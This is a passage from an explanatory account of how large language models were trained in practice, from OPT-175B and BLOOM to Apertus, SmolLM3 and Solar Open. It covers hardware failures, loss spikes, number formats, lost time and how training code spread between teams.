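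Meta's engineers did a series of other runs before the one that produced OPT-175B. They began with runs they called "kitchen-sink" runs, in which they tried many features and datasets on a smaller model and found serious problems in the data. Zhang and colleagues report that parts of the Pile, a public text collection, made the gradients of a 1.3-billion-parameter model jump, so they left those parts out. Some of the tuning runs that followed were useless because of an error in the tensor-parallel code. Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time because the program keeps running and the loss may still fall.

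The team also abandoned run 11, its first full-scale attempt, when live measurements showed major problems. It started again with run 12, which became OPT-175B. Most settings came from other groups' papers, but the peak learning rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, was twice GPT-3's.

Run 12 was itself a series of launches, each continuing from a checkpoint of an earlier one, often with different settings. A typical entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where the label apparently refers to the 52nd launch of run 12. Anyone repeating the run exactly would have to make all the same changes at the same steps.

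Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. They subtracted the manual restarts from the 100 or more servers they had replaced, which assumes roughly one bad server per restart.

If the estimate is right, hardware stopped the run about 105 times in two months, or once every 14 hours. On 124 servers, that is about 13 stops per 1,000 servers per day, more than three times Llama 3's rate of unexpected stops. The cloud provider sometimes caused problems too. According to an entry quoted on Hacker News, it accidentally deleted the entire cluster while adding spare servers.

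### When the loss diverged

The team also had to deal with divergences, in which the loss rose and did not come back down. The number format helps explain what the engineers saw. Meta trained in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't hold values above about 65,500 and rounds very small ones to zero. Many gradients are small enough to be lost to this rounding, so the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor before the backward pass, which enlarges all the gradients equally, and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. When a gradient gets too large for the format, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. After a long stretch without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

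In a divergence, the loss rose, the scaling factor collapsed towards zero and the activations in the model's last layer grew sharply. The factor collapsed because gradients kept overflowing however far the software lowered it. Zhang and colleagues responded as follows:

1. They looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the scaling factor was still at least 1.
2. They checked that the activations became smaller after that point, instead of growing without limit.
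3. They restarted from there with a lower learning rate, giving up all the training since that checkpoint.

Anyone can check the first condition by looking up a number. For the second, engineers had to judge a trend from a noisy curve. They also had to decide how far to lower the learning rate. They lowered it several times, so it followed a jagged line instead of the smooth decline they had planned.

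Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a threshold c, the software shrinks it to that length:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, c ÷ length of gradient)

The team lowered the clipping threshold c from 1.0 to 0.3, so a gradient of length 1.5 was now shortened by 80% instead of by a third. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this improved stability.

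They had mixed results with other changes. They replaced AdamW with a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor let the run recover from some divergences but not others. Moving to a newer version of Megatron-LM mid-run slowed the growth of the activations and made training faster. A normal paper would probably mention only the Megatron-LM upgrade, if it mentioned any of these changes.

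### Thirty-four, 56 or 63 days

Published accounts give two durations for OPT-175B's training, both longer than the calculated 34 days of computing. Susan Zhang, one of the lead engineers, has said training took 56 days. Meta's project log dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days counting both dates. The 63-day figure may include time spent on the abandoned run 11.

The 34 days measure necessary computing, and the other two figures measure time on the calendar. Dividing one by the other gives the effective share:

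34 ÷ 56 = 61%

34 ÷ 63 = 54%

Both figures are probably somewhat too low, because Zhang and colleagues report speeds of "up to" 147 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The average speed was presumably lower, so the necessary steps would have taken more than 34 days. Even so, the share was far below the 90% that Meta later reported for Llama 3 on 16 times as many GPUs.

The team lost 22 to 29 days, worth $1.3 million to $1.7 million at the price it put on idle GPUs. If the 105 hardware stops had caused all of this loss, each would have wasted five to seven hours. That seems too long for an automatic restart, so work discarded after divergences probably caused much of the loss. A Hacker News reader who went through the logbook concluded that the team couldn't fully use its machines until more than halfway through the project.

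### BigScience's trial runs

BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, published its notes during its training runs. It trained its models on Jean Zay, a French state-owned supercomputer, starting in 2021 with a model of 13 billion parameters. In one incident that August, the error message gave little information about what had gone wrong.

An uncorrectable GPU memory error stopped the job after many hours. Nobody was watching, so the scheduling software started the next job in the queue on the same server. That job immediately crashed with the message "out of memory". This normally means the model is too big, but the same model had been training for days. The engineers suspected a broken GPU, and the supercomputer's staff confirmed it.

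They could have told the scheduler to avoid that server, but their log did not show which server had produced the error. The next job happened to get different machines and ran normally. Afterwards the engineers gave each server its own log file with the server's name in the filename, a one-line change that few people would think to make before a job failed this way.

In another event in the same run, the loss jumped from 2.8 to 8.7 within about 20 steps, then took about 500 steps to recover. The engineers discussed possible causes but never explained the jump, and training continued.

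BigScience then tried training a model with 104 billion parameters. According to *Train 8*, the project's public description of this trial, the engineers never intended to finish it. They expected instability above 100 billion parameters and wanted to encounter it before the main run. They made it more likely by choosing an unusually wide model, with 32 layers of width 16,384. Its ratio of width to number of layers was 512, when 150 to 200 was normal. They saved a checkpoint every 300 steps so that they would never have to go back far, and recorded the loss at every step in case they needed to find the text that had caused a spike.

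The instability appeared, and several months of work did not fix it. The loss took about 2,000 steps to recover from some spikes but never recovered from most, and sometimes it drifted upwards without any spike. The engineers lowered the learning rate, skipped the data around a spike and changed the random seed, which usually just moved the problem to another step. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the trial a "complete failure" and attributes it mainly to FP16.

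### The change to BF16

FP16 can store 250 × 250 (62,500) but not 260 × 260 (67,600). BF16, another 16-bit format, uses more of its bits for a number's magnitude and fewer for its digits, so it covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Training tolerates this loss of precision well because each update is only a rough step in a useful direction. The engineers still add up gradients in 32 bits, since rounding errors would otherwise build up.

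The new format needed newer GPUs, which BigScience got only at the last moment, and software that did not yet exist. Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team wrote an optimiser for the format, and the engineers were still fixing bugs shortly before the run started.

Nvidia's and Microsoft's engineers also advised BigScience against FP16, having learned the same lesson from a 530-billion-parameter model. Meta's A100 GPUs also supported BF16, and the OPT paper does not explain why the team used FP16. The code BigScience used was public, but the group also had direct help from the code's developers throughout the project. Hugging Face thanks Nvidia's Megatron-LM team for answering "numerous questions" and Microsoft's developers for many weeks of work.

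### The BLOOM run

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as OPT-175B. Training began on 11 March 2022 on 384 A100 GPUs, with another 32 in reserve. BigScience (2022) published the loss curves during the run, and also posted intermediate checkpoints and an address for questions.

Hugging Face's engineers found the two months before training harder than the run itself. Their software worked on a few servers but froze on 48. They got it running by splitting the optimiser's parameters into smaller groups and turning on a debugging option that makes the CPU wait for each GPU operation. A reader can copy both settings without knowing why they helped. The model's unusually large vocabulary caused another problem, because the input table took up 7.2 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for an ordinary layer. The engineers therefore counted the table as a layer when they divided the model into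 pipeline stages.

Once training started, one person at a time could usually monitor it. One or two GPUs failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint about every three hours, so each failure lost them an hour and a half of work on average. Several other problems, such as a full disk and a bug in PyTorch, each stopped training for 5 to 10 hours. People in Europe and western Canada covered most of the day between them, but the scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the engineers wrote a workaround that let colleagues stop it too.

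BLOOM's effective share takes a little more arithmetic to work out. GENCI, the French agency that paid for the computing time, gives a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or 117 days on 384 GPUs. According to BigScience, the model processed 366 billion tokens at about 4.2 million per step, which makes about 87,000 full-sized steps. BigScience also reported that each step took about 105 seconds, so the necessary steps took about 106 of the 117 days.

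| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 992 | 384 |
| Time on the calendar | 56 or 63 days | 117 days |
| Necessary computing | 34 days | 106 days |
| Effective share | 54 to 61% | about 90% |
| Hardware stops per 1,000 servers per day | about 13 | 3 to 6 |
| Number format | FP16 | BF16 |

GPU failures caused only one or two of BLOOM's 11 lost days. The longer outages, checkpoint saving and slower steps early in the run probably account for most of the rest.

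The comparison makes BigScience look better than it should, because its 117 days exclude the failed 104-billion-parameter trial, while Meta spent some of its 63 days learning similar lessons during the real run. BigScience also allowed for downtime when it chose the model's size and the amount of data, and it finished on schedule.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and PaLM

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on far less hardware, using 96 A100 GPUs in 12 servers provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) is a technical report rather than a diary, but it is unusually open about decisions and mistakes. The volunteers lacked the resources to test different settings at that size, so they estimated a learning rate from the ones OpenAI had published for smaller and larger versions of GPT-3.

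They also admit to a coding error that changed the model's design. Two blocks in each layer were supposed to share a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range, but the code gave each block its own. By the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Later experiments on small models showed no difference in performance, but anyone who rebuilt the model from the intended design would have got a slightly different one.

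Google disclosed much less about running PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 6,144 of its own chips, but its account of loss spikes influenced later practice. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss spiked about 20 times while training the largest model, at irregular intervals and despite gradient clipping. Each time, the team restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not spike again at the same point.

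To test whether bad data caused the spikes, Chowdhery and colleagues trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint, and saw no spike. They concluded that a spike needs both a particular batch and a particular state of the model. Bekman and Foreman (2024) repeat this conclusion and the recipe in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, and add that Google's team never found the underlying cause.

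Google's test went further than anything in Meta's published account, which describes the problems and the fixes. But the test rules out only one simple explanation. Google's team did not report restarting from the same checkpoint with the same data to see whether the spike would return, so readers can't be sure that skipping the data was necessary.

### What readers could copy

The same problems recur across these documents, whoever ran the training. Readers could adopt some of the remedies directly, but others required someone to make a decision during the run.

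| Problem | Where it occurred | What a reader could copy | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken servers | OPT-175B, BLOOM and its trials | Regular checkpoints, spare servers, tests before a restart, a log for each server | Whether an error came from the hardware or the code |
| Loss spikes and divergences | OPT-175B, BigScience's trials, PaLM | Going back to an earlier checkpoint, then lowering the learning rate or skipping data | Whether to wait for recovery, and how far to go back |
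| Numbers too large for FP16 | OPT-175B, the 104-billion-parameter trial | BF16, with gradients summed in 32 bits | When to give up on a failing run |
| Too little computing to search for settings | OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B | Settings from earlier papers | Which settings to change for a different model |
| Faults that appear only at full scale | OPT-175B, BLOOM | A rehearsal on all the servers | When the system was ready to start |
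| Crashes with nobody watching | BigScience's trials | Automatic alerts and restarts, several people able to stop a job | When to stop retrying and investigate |

The last column is hard to reduce to rules, as the decision whether to wait shows. BigScience's smaller model recovered from its spike on its own in 500 steps, but the larger one usually did not recover. An engineer who had learned patience from the smaller run would have wasted days on the larger one, and one who knew only the larger run might have thrown away good work on the smaller one.

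Meta's engineers presented OPT-175B at @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, and their topics included the limits of transferring results from small experiments to large runs.

Some of this knowledge was new only to people in machine learning. One Hacker News reader compared the logbook to a nightmare and wondered why the cluster was so unstable. Another replied that such instability was roughly normal for a supercomputer. Operators of scientific supercomputers had dealt with failing servers and checkpoints for decades. BigScience could rely on Jean Zay's staff to replace broken GPUs, but nobody had comparable experience with a diverging language model.

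### How much the diaries prove

The diaries are good evidence that events such as the deletion of a cluster happened, because the people who wrote the entries had to fix these problems and had little reason to invent them. The diaries also record work that final figures leave out. Meta AI notes that most companies do not report the computing used for experiments before the final run, which can be ten times as much as the run itself uses.

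The diaries are much weaker evidence about what worked. When Meta's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, they also lowered the learning rate, so nobody can tell whether the run would have recovered without the lower rate. The evidence for BF16 is stronger, since FP16 gave trouble in two very different models and there is a clear mechanism. But BLOOM also differed from the failed trial in other ways. Its width was about 205 times its number of layers instead of 512, and it had an extra normalisation step after the input table, which the engineers had found made the earlier model much more stable. Hugging Face says it "believes" BF16 made the difference, and mentions other improvements in the same sentence.

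The diaries also can't be used to estimate how often large runs failed in those years, because the sample is small and self-selected. Meta published its logbook after the run had succeeded, and a company that had wasted two months on a model it couldn't use would have had little reason to do the same. BigScience's failed trial is public mainly because the project had decided to work in the open before anyone knew the outcome.

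### What later teams no longer have to solve

The switch to BF16, which became the usual choice once suitable GPUs were common, has largely solved the number-format problem, at least for 16-bit training. Meta's engineers restarted their run by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures, but software now handles most such restarts. Engineers also have better tools for jobs that freeze without a useful message. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, for example, helps them diagnose collective operations that never finish.

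Loss spikes are rarer but have not disappeared. While the Marin project was training its 32-billion-parameter model, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. The team tried skipping the step, as Google had done, and then a different optimiser, but neither solved the problem. It then added QK-norm, which limits the size of the numbers that attention compares. The engineers admitted that other groups had already learned to do this, and said they had put it off themselves because their trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly.

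Errors in a team's own code are still as awkward to disclose as they were in 2021. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) complains that published reports still show only what worked and leave out problems such as loss spikes, data-loading failures at two in the morning and a subtle bug in tensor parallelism. Errors in the same part of the code had spoiled Meta's early runs in 2021.

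## Later run reports from public and smaller teams, 2024–2026

By 2025, a team preparing its first large run could read the OPT-175B logbook and BigScience's notes, copy settings that had worked elsewhere and download a training framework. Reports on runs in Switzerland, in South Korea and at Hugging Face show that teams still had problems, mostly with storage, drivers, network software and data handling. Hugging Face also had to restart a run because of an error in its tensor-parallel code.

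### Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

Apertus is a fully open language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on the centre's largest machine, Alps. Alps has 10,752 GH200 modules, each combining an Nvidia GPU with an ordinary processor. Each server holds four modules. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) made both Alps and its network, Slingshot. Training the larger model took over 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.

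*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the run mainly from the computing centre's perspective. Preparations began in 2024, and pre-training ran from March to early August 2025. The parts of the machine were already in regular use, but nobody had run them all under load together for months at a time. In early runs, speed varied widely between launches with identical settings, and jobs often crashed.

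CSCS's engineers timed collective operations separately from training and found that they slowed down on large numbers of servers. With their industry partners, they traced the problem to libfabric, an open library that connects training software to the network. The Slingshot network can sort messages into traffic classes, so that short, urgent ones don't wait behind bulk data. Some large transfers begin with a small request, and libfabric was sending these requests in the default class. When the network was busy, the requests got stuck and the transfers could not begin. The engineers changed libfabric to use the right class, and the library has included the fix since version 2.2.

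Servers also crashed during long jobs because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A race condition is an error that occurs only when two operations overlap in a certain order, and calls from the GPU driver could trigger this one. A developer with an Nvidia address had publicly posted a fix in April 2022, but three years later the newest kernel validated for Alps still lacked it. Once the engineers had found which function was causing the crashes, they built their own corrected version of it into Nvidia's driver rather than wait for another kernel.

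The third fault stopped jobs at launch. It was intermittent and hard to reproduce in tests, and it became more likely as jobs grew, until nearly every large launch failed. Occasional crashes in libnvrtc, an Nvidia library that compiles GPU programs while a job is starting, caused the fault. The library came with a container, a ready-made software package from Nvidia. The engineers had first suspected the training code.

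A rare crash is enough to stop a large job because every process has to start. If each of N processes fails with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Coles and colleagues report a similar fault in their later reinforcement-learning work, where programs on the same server sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of a collision was about 0.6% at small scale and about 78% on 256 servers, close to the 79% the formula gives for p = 0.6% and N = 256. An engineer testing on one server would have needed about 170 attempts, on average, to see the fault once.

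Nvidia soon had a container without the libnvrtc defect, but the training code still depended on the PyTorch version in the old one. So the engineers made their own container with a newer libnvrtc, and moved to Nvidia's newer container later.

The GH200 also caused a kind of failure that was not possible on the hardware in the earlier diaries, because its processor and GPU can use each other's memory. Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in GPU memory, and a defect kept it from clearing them reliably, so jobs ran out of memory on different servers each time. CSCS cleared the copies before every job and rejected any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. The copies could still build up during a long run until Nvidia fixed the problem in a later driver.

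### Which repairs needed the manufacturers

| Fault | What users saw | Remedy | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests in the wrong traffic class | Slow collective operations on many servers | Corrected libfabric | CSCS with HPE |
| Race condition in Linux | Server crashes in long jobs | Corrected function in the GPU driver | CSCS with industry partners |
| Defective runtime compiler | Crashes at launch | Newer compiler library | Nvidia; CSCS built the interim container |
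| Files left in GPU memory | Jobs out of memory | Clearing before each job, then a new driver | CSCS, then Nvidia |
| Driver feature that moves data between memories | Unpredictable speed | Switching it off, then a new driver | CSCS, then Nvidia |
| Training data on busy shared disks | Speed that varied with other users' jobs | Solid-state storage | CSCS |
| Compiled GPU programs on shared disks | Occasional crashes | Storage in each server's own memory | CSCS |

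CSCS could fix storage problems on its own and work around several other faults temporarily, but lasting fixes to the chip and network software mostly came from the manufacturers or from joint work with them. The paper's co-authors include three HPE engineers and one from Nvidia. A national centre with one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers can expect this kind of help, but a small company renting a few dozen servers might have to wait for the next software release.

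Storage problems that had disappeared with the larger model came back with the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model ran on fewer servers, but it processed text so much faster that it put more load on the disks.

### Apertus's speed and lost time

On 4,096 GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter model processed about 723 tokens per second per GPU. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates the run at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, or 4.5 × 10¹¹ per token. Nvidia rates the GH200 at 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was

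723 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 33%

Meta reached 41% utilisation for Llama 3 405B with four times as many GPUs. Part of the difference may come from a limit on electrical power. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) note in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the next version, that Alps limits each module to 660 watts, too little to reach the rated speed. Other academic runs have had much lower utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Turkish legal model trained on H100 GPUs at MareNostrum 5, a Spanish supercomputer, though small models generally use GPUs less efficiently.

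The Apertus team also ran a strong-scaling test from 32 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. Efficiency at 4,096 GPUs was about 80%, so 128 times as many GPUs processed tokens about 102 times as fast. Merging many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones helped, because every exchange has a fixed delay.

At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 59 days on 4,096 GPUs. The technical report gives 90 days as a realistic figure once the system is working properly. Dividing 59 by 90 gives an effective share of about 65%, close to OPT-175B's 54 to 61% and far below BLOOM's 90%. The 59 days assume full speed throughout, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. But Xu and colleagues found a similar loss in the next campaign, where the 70-billion-parameter model's overall progress was about 30% slower than its sustained speed.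 The lost time went on starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and waiting before failures. The three main stages of that run took 734 hours and 101 jobs, or about seven hours per job, though some jobs ended because their time slot ran out.

Some of the lost time may have been avoidable. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, and attributes that interval to the Young–Daly formula. By the team's account, a save took a few seconds and failures were a few hours apart. If a save takes five seconds and failures are four hours apart, the formula gives an interval of about six minutes. Saving every 24 minutes instead raises the expected share of time lost from 2.6% to 5.3%. The team may have saved less often partly because a full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.2 terabytes.

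### A steady loss curve

The Apertus team saw no major loss spikes over 15 trillion tokens and had almost none of the divergences that Meta and BigScience had. The larger model's loss became an invalid number once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to a checkpoint and repeated the steps. The team trained in BF16 and used QK-norm, which the Marin project added to its 32-billion-parameter model only after a spike. It also set the gradient clipping threshold at 0.1, compared with OPT-175B's 0.3, so clipping applied at almost every step.

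The larger Apertus model's run may have been stable partly because the model learned too slowly. Its peak learning rate was 10⁻⁵, a twelfth of OPT-175B's, although the two models used different optimisers, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Models usually improve noticeably when the learning rate falls at the end of training, but this one did not. The team suspected that the peak rate had been too low, and Xu and colleagues later got better results from this model with twice the rate.

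Late in training, the team switched to 8-bit numbers, a smaller format than FP16 or BF16, and the run became about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion more tokens, or 2% of the total, the loss rose sharply, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued in BF16.

### The second Apertus campaign

For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team trained the same two models further on text, images and audio, again on Alps. This is a rough test of how much a team carries over from one training campaign to the next.

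Much of the earlier knowledge of the machine carried over. On 256 servers, training speed dropped about tenfold, but only after a job loaded a checkpoint. CSCS's engineers had seen similar trouble before. They traced the drop to a limit in the network software's record of available memory and published the remedy. HPE's earlier correction prevented a separate slowdown on more than 256 servers. Every job now began by testing its servers, so that a bad one could be removed before training started.

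Xu and colleagues discarded their first run of the 8-billion-parameter model because of two mistakes. They had doubled the peak learning rate because the higher rate did better in small trials, but it turned out to be wrong for the real run. They had also trained without the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The data was in team members' personal directories, with no complete list, so the launch scripts found only part of it and no error message appeared. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the model's test results did not.

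For the larger model, the team tested learning rates on a checkpoint of that model instead of relying on small trials. A few tens of billions of tokens were enough to show that the doubled rate, which had been wrong for the smaller model, was right for this one.

The team also lost some of its prepared data when automatic clean-up rules deleted files from temporary storage, and had to generate it again. In the first campaign, programs checking websites' current permissions sent so many requests that internet providers suspected an attack. CSCS changed its procedures, but in the second campaign, programs collecting images repeatedly contacted blacklisted addresses, and providers blocked an internet address that other scientific projects on Alps also used.

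### SmolLM3 and the restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) presents a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. The run used 384 H100 GPUs in 48 servers for nearly a month. The company had already trained several models, and its engineers tested their design choices at the full model size. But each trial used at most 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the planned amount, and the problems in the full run came from things the trials did not cover.

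Training slowed sharply within hours of launch. The trials had used a small part of the data, while the real run needed all 24 terabytes. The shared storage kept frequently used files nearby and moved others to a slower remote store. It was nearly full, so it moved away training files that the run still needed. Hugging Face copied the whole dataset to every server's own drives. Copying the data to a replacement server would have taken an hour and a half, so the engineers kept a spare server with the data already on it.

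Training speed still dropped at intervals. The engineers suspected hardware, but found the same drops on a single server, whichever one they tested. When they reduced the planned number of steps from over 3 million to 32,000, the drops shrank. The data loader, the program that supplies text to the GPUs, was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The team replaced it with the loader from its previous model. That loader read long documents in order, so one poor file could fill a batch and make the loss noisy. Shuffling the data in advance took about an hour and fixed the problem.

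After the relaunch, the loss fell smoothly for two days. Then, at about 1 trillion tokens, tests showed the 3-billion-parameter model doing worse than Hugging Face's earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, had done at the same point. The engineers found the cause by elimination:

1. They listed the differences between the two runs and set aside the changes to the design and data that their trials had already tested.
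2. The main remaining difference was tensor parallelism. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, while SmolLM3 needed two GPUs to share each layer.
3. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss and worse test results.
4. They compared the parameters of the two versions and found that both GPUs had used the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting values.

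If the GPUs holding the two halves of a split layer use the same seed, both halves start with the same values. In the feed-forward block, where the output is f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂, this makes A₁ equal to A₂ and B₁ equal to B₂. The two terms are then identical and their weights receive identical gradients, so training doesn't separate them. In the extreme case, the model behaves like a narrower one. Hugging Face describes a milder effect, in which the model kept learning but less efficiently than it should have. The team fixed the problem by adding each GPU's position in its group to the seed.

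The 3-billion-parameter trials could not reveal this error because they all used tensor parallelism, so every version had it. The trials could still show, for example, which of two data mixtures was better. Exposing the error required a comparison with a model trained without it, which Hugging Face could make because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints. A team training its first model would have had no such checkpoints of its own, though it could have asked another group for theirs.

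The engineers found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor results. They restarted because they expected the flawed run to produce a model hardly better than SmolLM2 at nearly twice the cost. The discarded trillion tokens were about 9% of the planned total.

### Solar Open on new hardware

The Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open on 480 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in 60 servers, soon after the chip's release. This is the cluster whose failures Lablup analysed. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, of which each token uses 12 billion. Upstage chose that size so it could train on about 20 trillion tokens within three months.

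The deadline made speed critical. Each GPU processed 5,500 tokens per second on 16 servers, but on 60 servers this fell 22% to 4,267. At that speed, training on the planned 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 111 days. The engineers had divided the model's state among all 480 GPUs, so the GPUs had to exchange data across the whole cluster. They switched to six copies of the model, each divided among 80 GPUs, and exchanged only gradients between copies. By the 16-byte rule, this raised the stored state from 3.4 to 21 GB per GPU, which still fit in memory. Speed rose to 5,400 tokens per second per GPU, enough to finish in 88 days.

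TorchTitan, the framework Upstage used, already offered this arrangement, so once the engineers recognised the problem, they did not have to invent a remedy. They found other gains by reading the code closely. One routine converted numbers to 32 bits for accuracy and never converted them back, which needlessly slowed later operations. Another prepared data for expert parallelism, which Upstage wasn't using. These and other changes raised the speed to 7,200 tokens per second, enough to finish the full run in 66 days. The listed gains, multiplied together, would double the initial speed of 4,000, but the measured speed rose by only 80%, so the credit given to each change is approximate.

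Some problems came from using a new chip, Nvidia's B200. Triton, a tool for compiling GPU programs, did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the B200 needed, so the engineers had to patch it by hand. Gradients also became unstable when one operation processed too many tokens at once. Limiting the number of tokens fixed this and made training slightly faster.

Data loading on this cluster took eight hours because every process loaded the complete dataset before selecting its share. Training stopped about every 56 hours, so that delay at each restart would have taken up an eighth of the total time. The fix was to give each process separate files. Upstage presents this simply as a change to its data loading and does not mention the investigation by several companies that Lablup describes, so someone who read only Upstage's report might underestimate how hard the fix was to find.

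### Loss spikes in the newest open runs

Apertus had a steady loss curve, but spikes still occurred in other runs. *K2-V2* (2025), about a later model in the LLM360 project's K2 series, reports that most spikes came in the first 40% of training. The team waited out the narrow ones and went back to a checkpoint only for wide ones that it judged harmful. This is a clearer policy than Meta's engineers had in 2021, although it still requires someone to judge which spikes are wide.

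*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked throughout training. In the first phase, 69% of spike episodes occurred on branches that the team later abandoned by returning to an earlier checkpoint, as did 35% in the second phase. A loss curve showing only the steps that led to the final model would therefore make the run look much more stable than it was. Gradient size gave little warning of a spike, and only in the last ten steps before it.

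The K2-Horizon team thinks spikes persisted because the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of training. Apertus also kept its rate constant for 90% of training but had no major spikes, so a constant rate alone can't be the cause. Apertus's rate was unusually low, though, which may explain the difference.

Some teams now use AI agents to find faults. In *No Second Run* (2026), agents with access to a run's measurements, code, settings and data helped find and fix five faults that involved several parts of the system, including problems with data loading, data quality and the optimiser. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an agent that reads the records from each process in a failed job and chooses the least resource-intensive test that could disprove its current explanation, such as a run on fewer servers. It then reruns the original job with one change to confirm the cause. If a single job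 can't test any of the remaining explanations, a human reviewer decides what to do next. Hugging Face's engineers used a similar approach when they reproduced their speed drops on one server. The solved cases are encouraging, but they don't show how many faults the agents missed.

### Did open know-how close the gap?

| Run | GPUs | Team | Framework | Main surprise | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
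| Apertus, 70 billion | Up to 4,096 GH200 | Two universities and a national computing centre | Adapted Megatron-LM | Faults in network, kernel and compiler software | CSCS with HPE and Nvidia |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 1,024 GH200 | Largely the same institutions | Adapted Megatron-LM | Missing data and an unsuitable learning rate | The research team, by restarting |
| SmolLM3 | 384 H100 | Hugging Face | Nanotron, its own | Same random seed on both GPUs sharing a layer | The team itself |
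| Solar Open | 480 B200 | Upstage, with Lablup operating the cluster | TorchTitan | Lower speed on 60 servers and eight-hour data loading | Upstage, with several companies on storage |

These teams mostly avoided the failures that the early diaries had described best. Apertus avoided the problems caused by FP16's limited range, and each of its jobs queued the next, which resumed from a regularly saved checkpoint. Upstage found an existing fix for its scaling problem in TorchTitan. Published knowledge probably explains much of this, but hardware and software had also improved, and nobody trained the same models without that knowledge for comparison.

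Later teams also had other failures similar to ones already described publicly, though the specific fault was new each time. BigScience's software for training BLOOM had worked on a few servers but frozen on 48. Apertus, SmolLM3 and Solar Open all had storage or data-loading problems that became serious only in full production. A team that had read the BLOOM notes would have known to test on every server, but even that might not have helped Hugging Face, whose data loader for SmolLM3 slowed down only when the planned run was millions of steps long.

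The GH200's memory trouble and the B200's missing software support arose because the hardware was new. But the kernel crashes on Alps came from an old error with a public fix, and a complete list of files would have prevented the missing data in Apertus 1.5.

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power can now pre-train a model like Llama 3. That may be right for the people who prepare and watch the training, but it leaves out those who keep the cluster working. Apertus needed many of them, and the Alps paper has twelve co-authors from the computing centre alone. Even with their help, Apertus used only about a seventy-fifth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

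Later teams will not have to repeat all of this work. PyTorch's developers have since fixed the B200 compilation and gradient problems that Upstage had to work around, and libfabric includes the correction for Slingshot. Teams that install current versions get these fixes even if they have not read about the earlier runs.

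## What shared code shows about how methods spread

When the corrected traffic class went into libfabric, everyone who later installed the library got it, whether or not they had heard of Apertus. Public code makes some of this borrowing traceable. A fork, which is a copy of a project that another group develops further, proves that the group had the code. Training a model with it proves that they got it to work, but not that they understood it. Author lists and acknowledgements sometimes show who helped.

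### Megatron-LM and its descendants

Nvidia released the code of Megatron-LM in September 2019. GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, two earlier systems from Google, required users to rewrite their models and relied on special compilers. *Megatron-LM* instead describes two small operations that a programmer inserts into an ordinary PyTorch model, at the start and end of each block that is split across GPUs. One passes its input on unchanged in the forward pass and sums gradients across GPUs in the backward pass, and the other does the reverse. Each takes a few lines of code, which probably helps explain why the method spread widely.

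By the summer of 2022, Microsoft, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had all trained large models with parts of Megatron-LM. AI21's model, Jurassic-1, was closed, so outsiders could not have discovered the reuse by inspecting its code. Megatron-LM's method of splitting layers later spread beyond training. *Towards Pareto Optimal Throughput in Small Language Model Serving* (2024) reports that vLLM, which runs trained models, splits layers in the same way.

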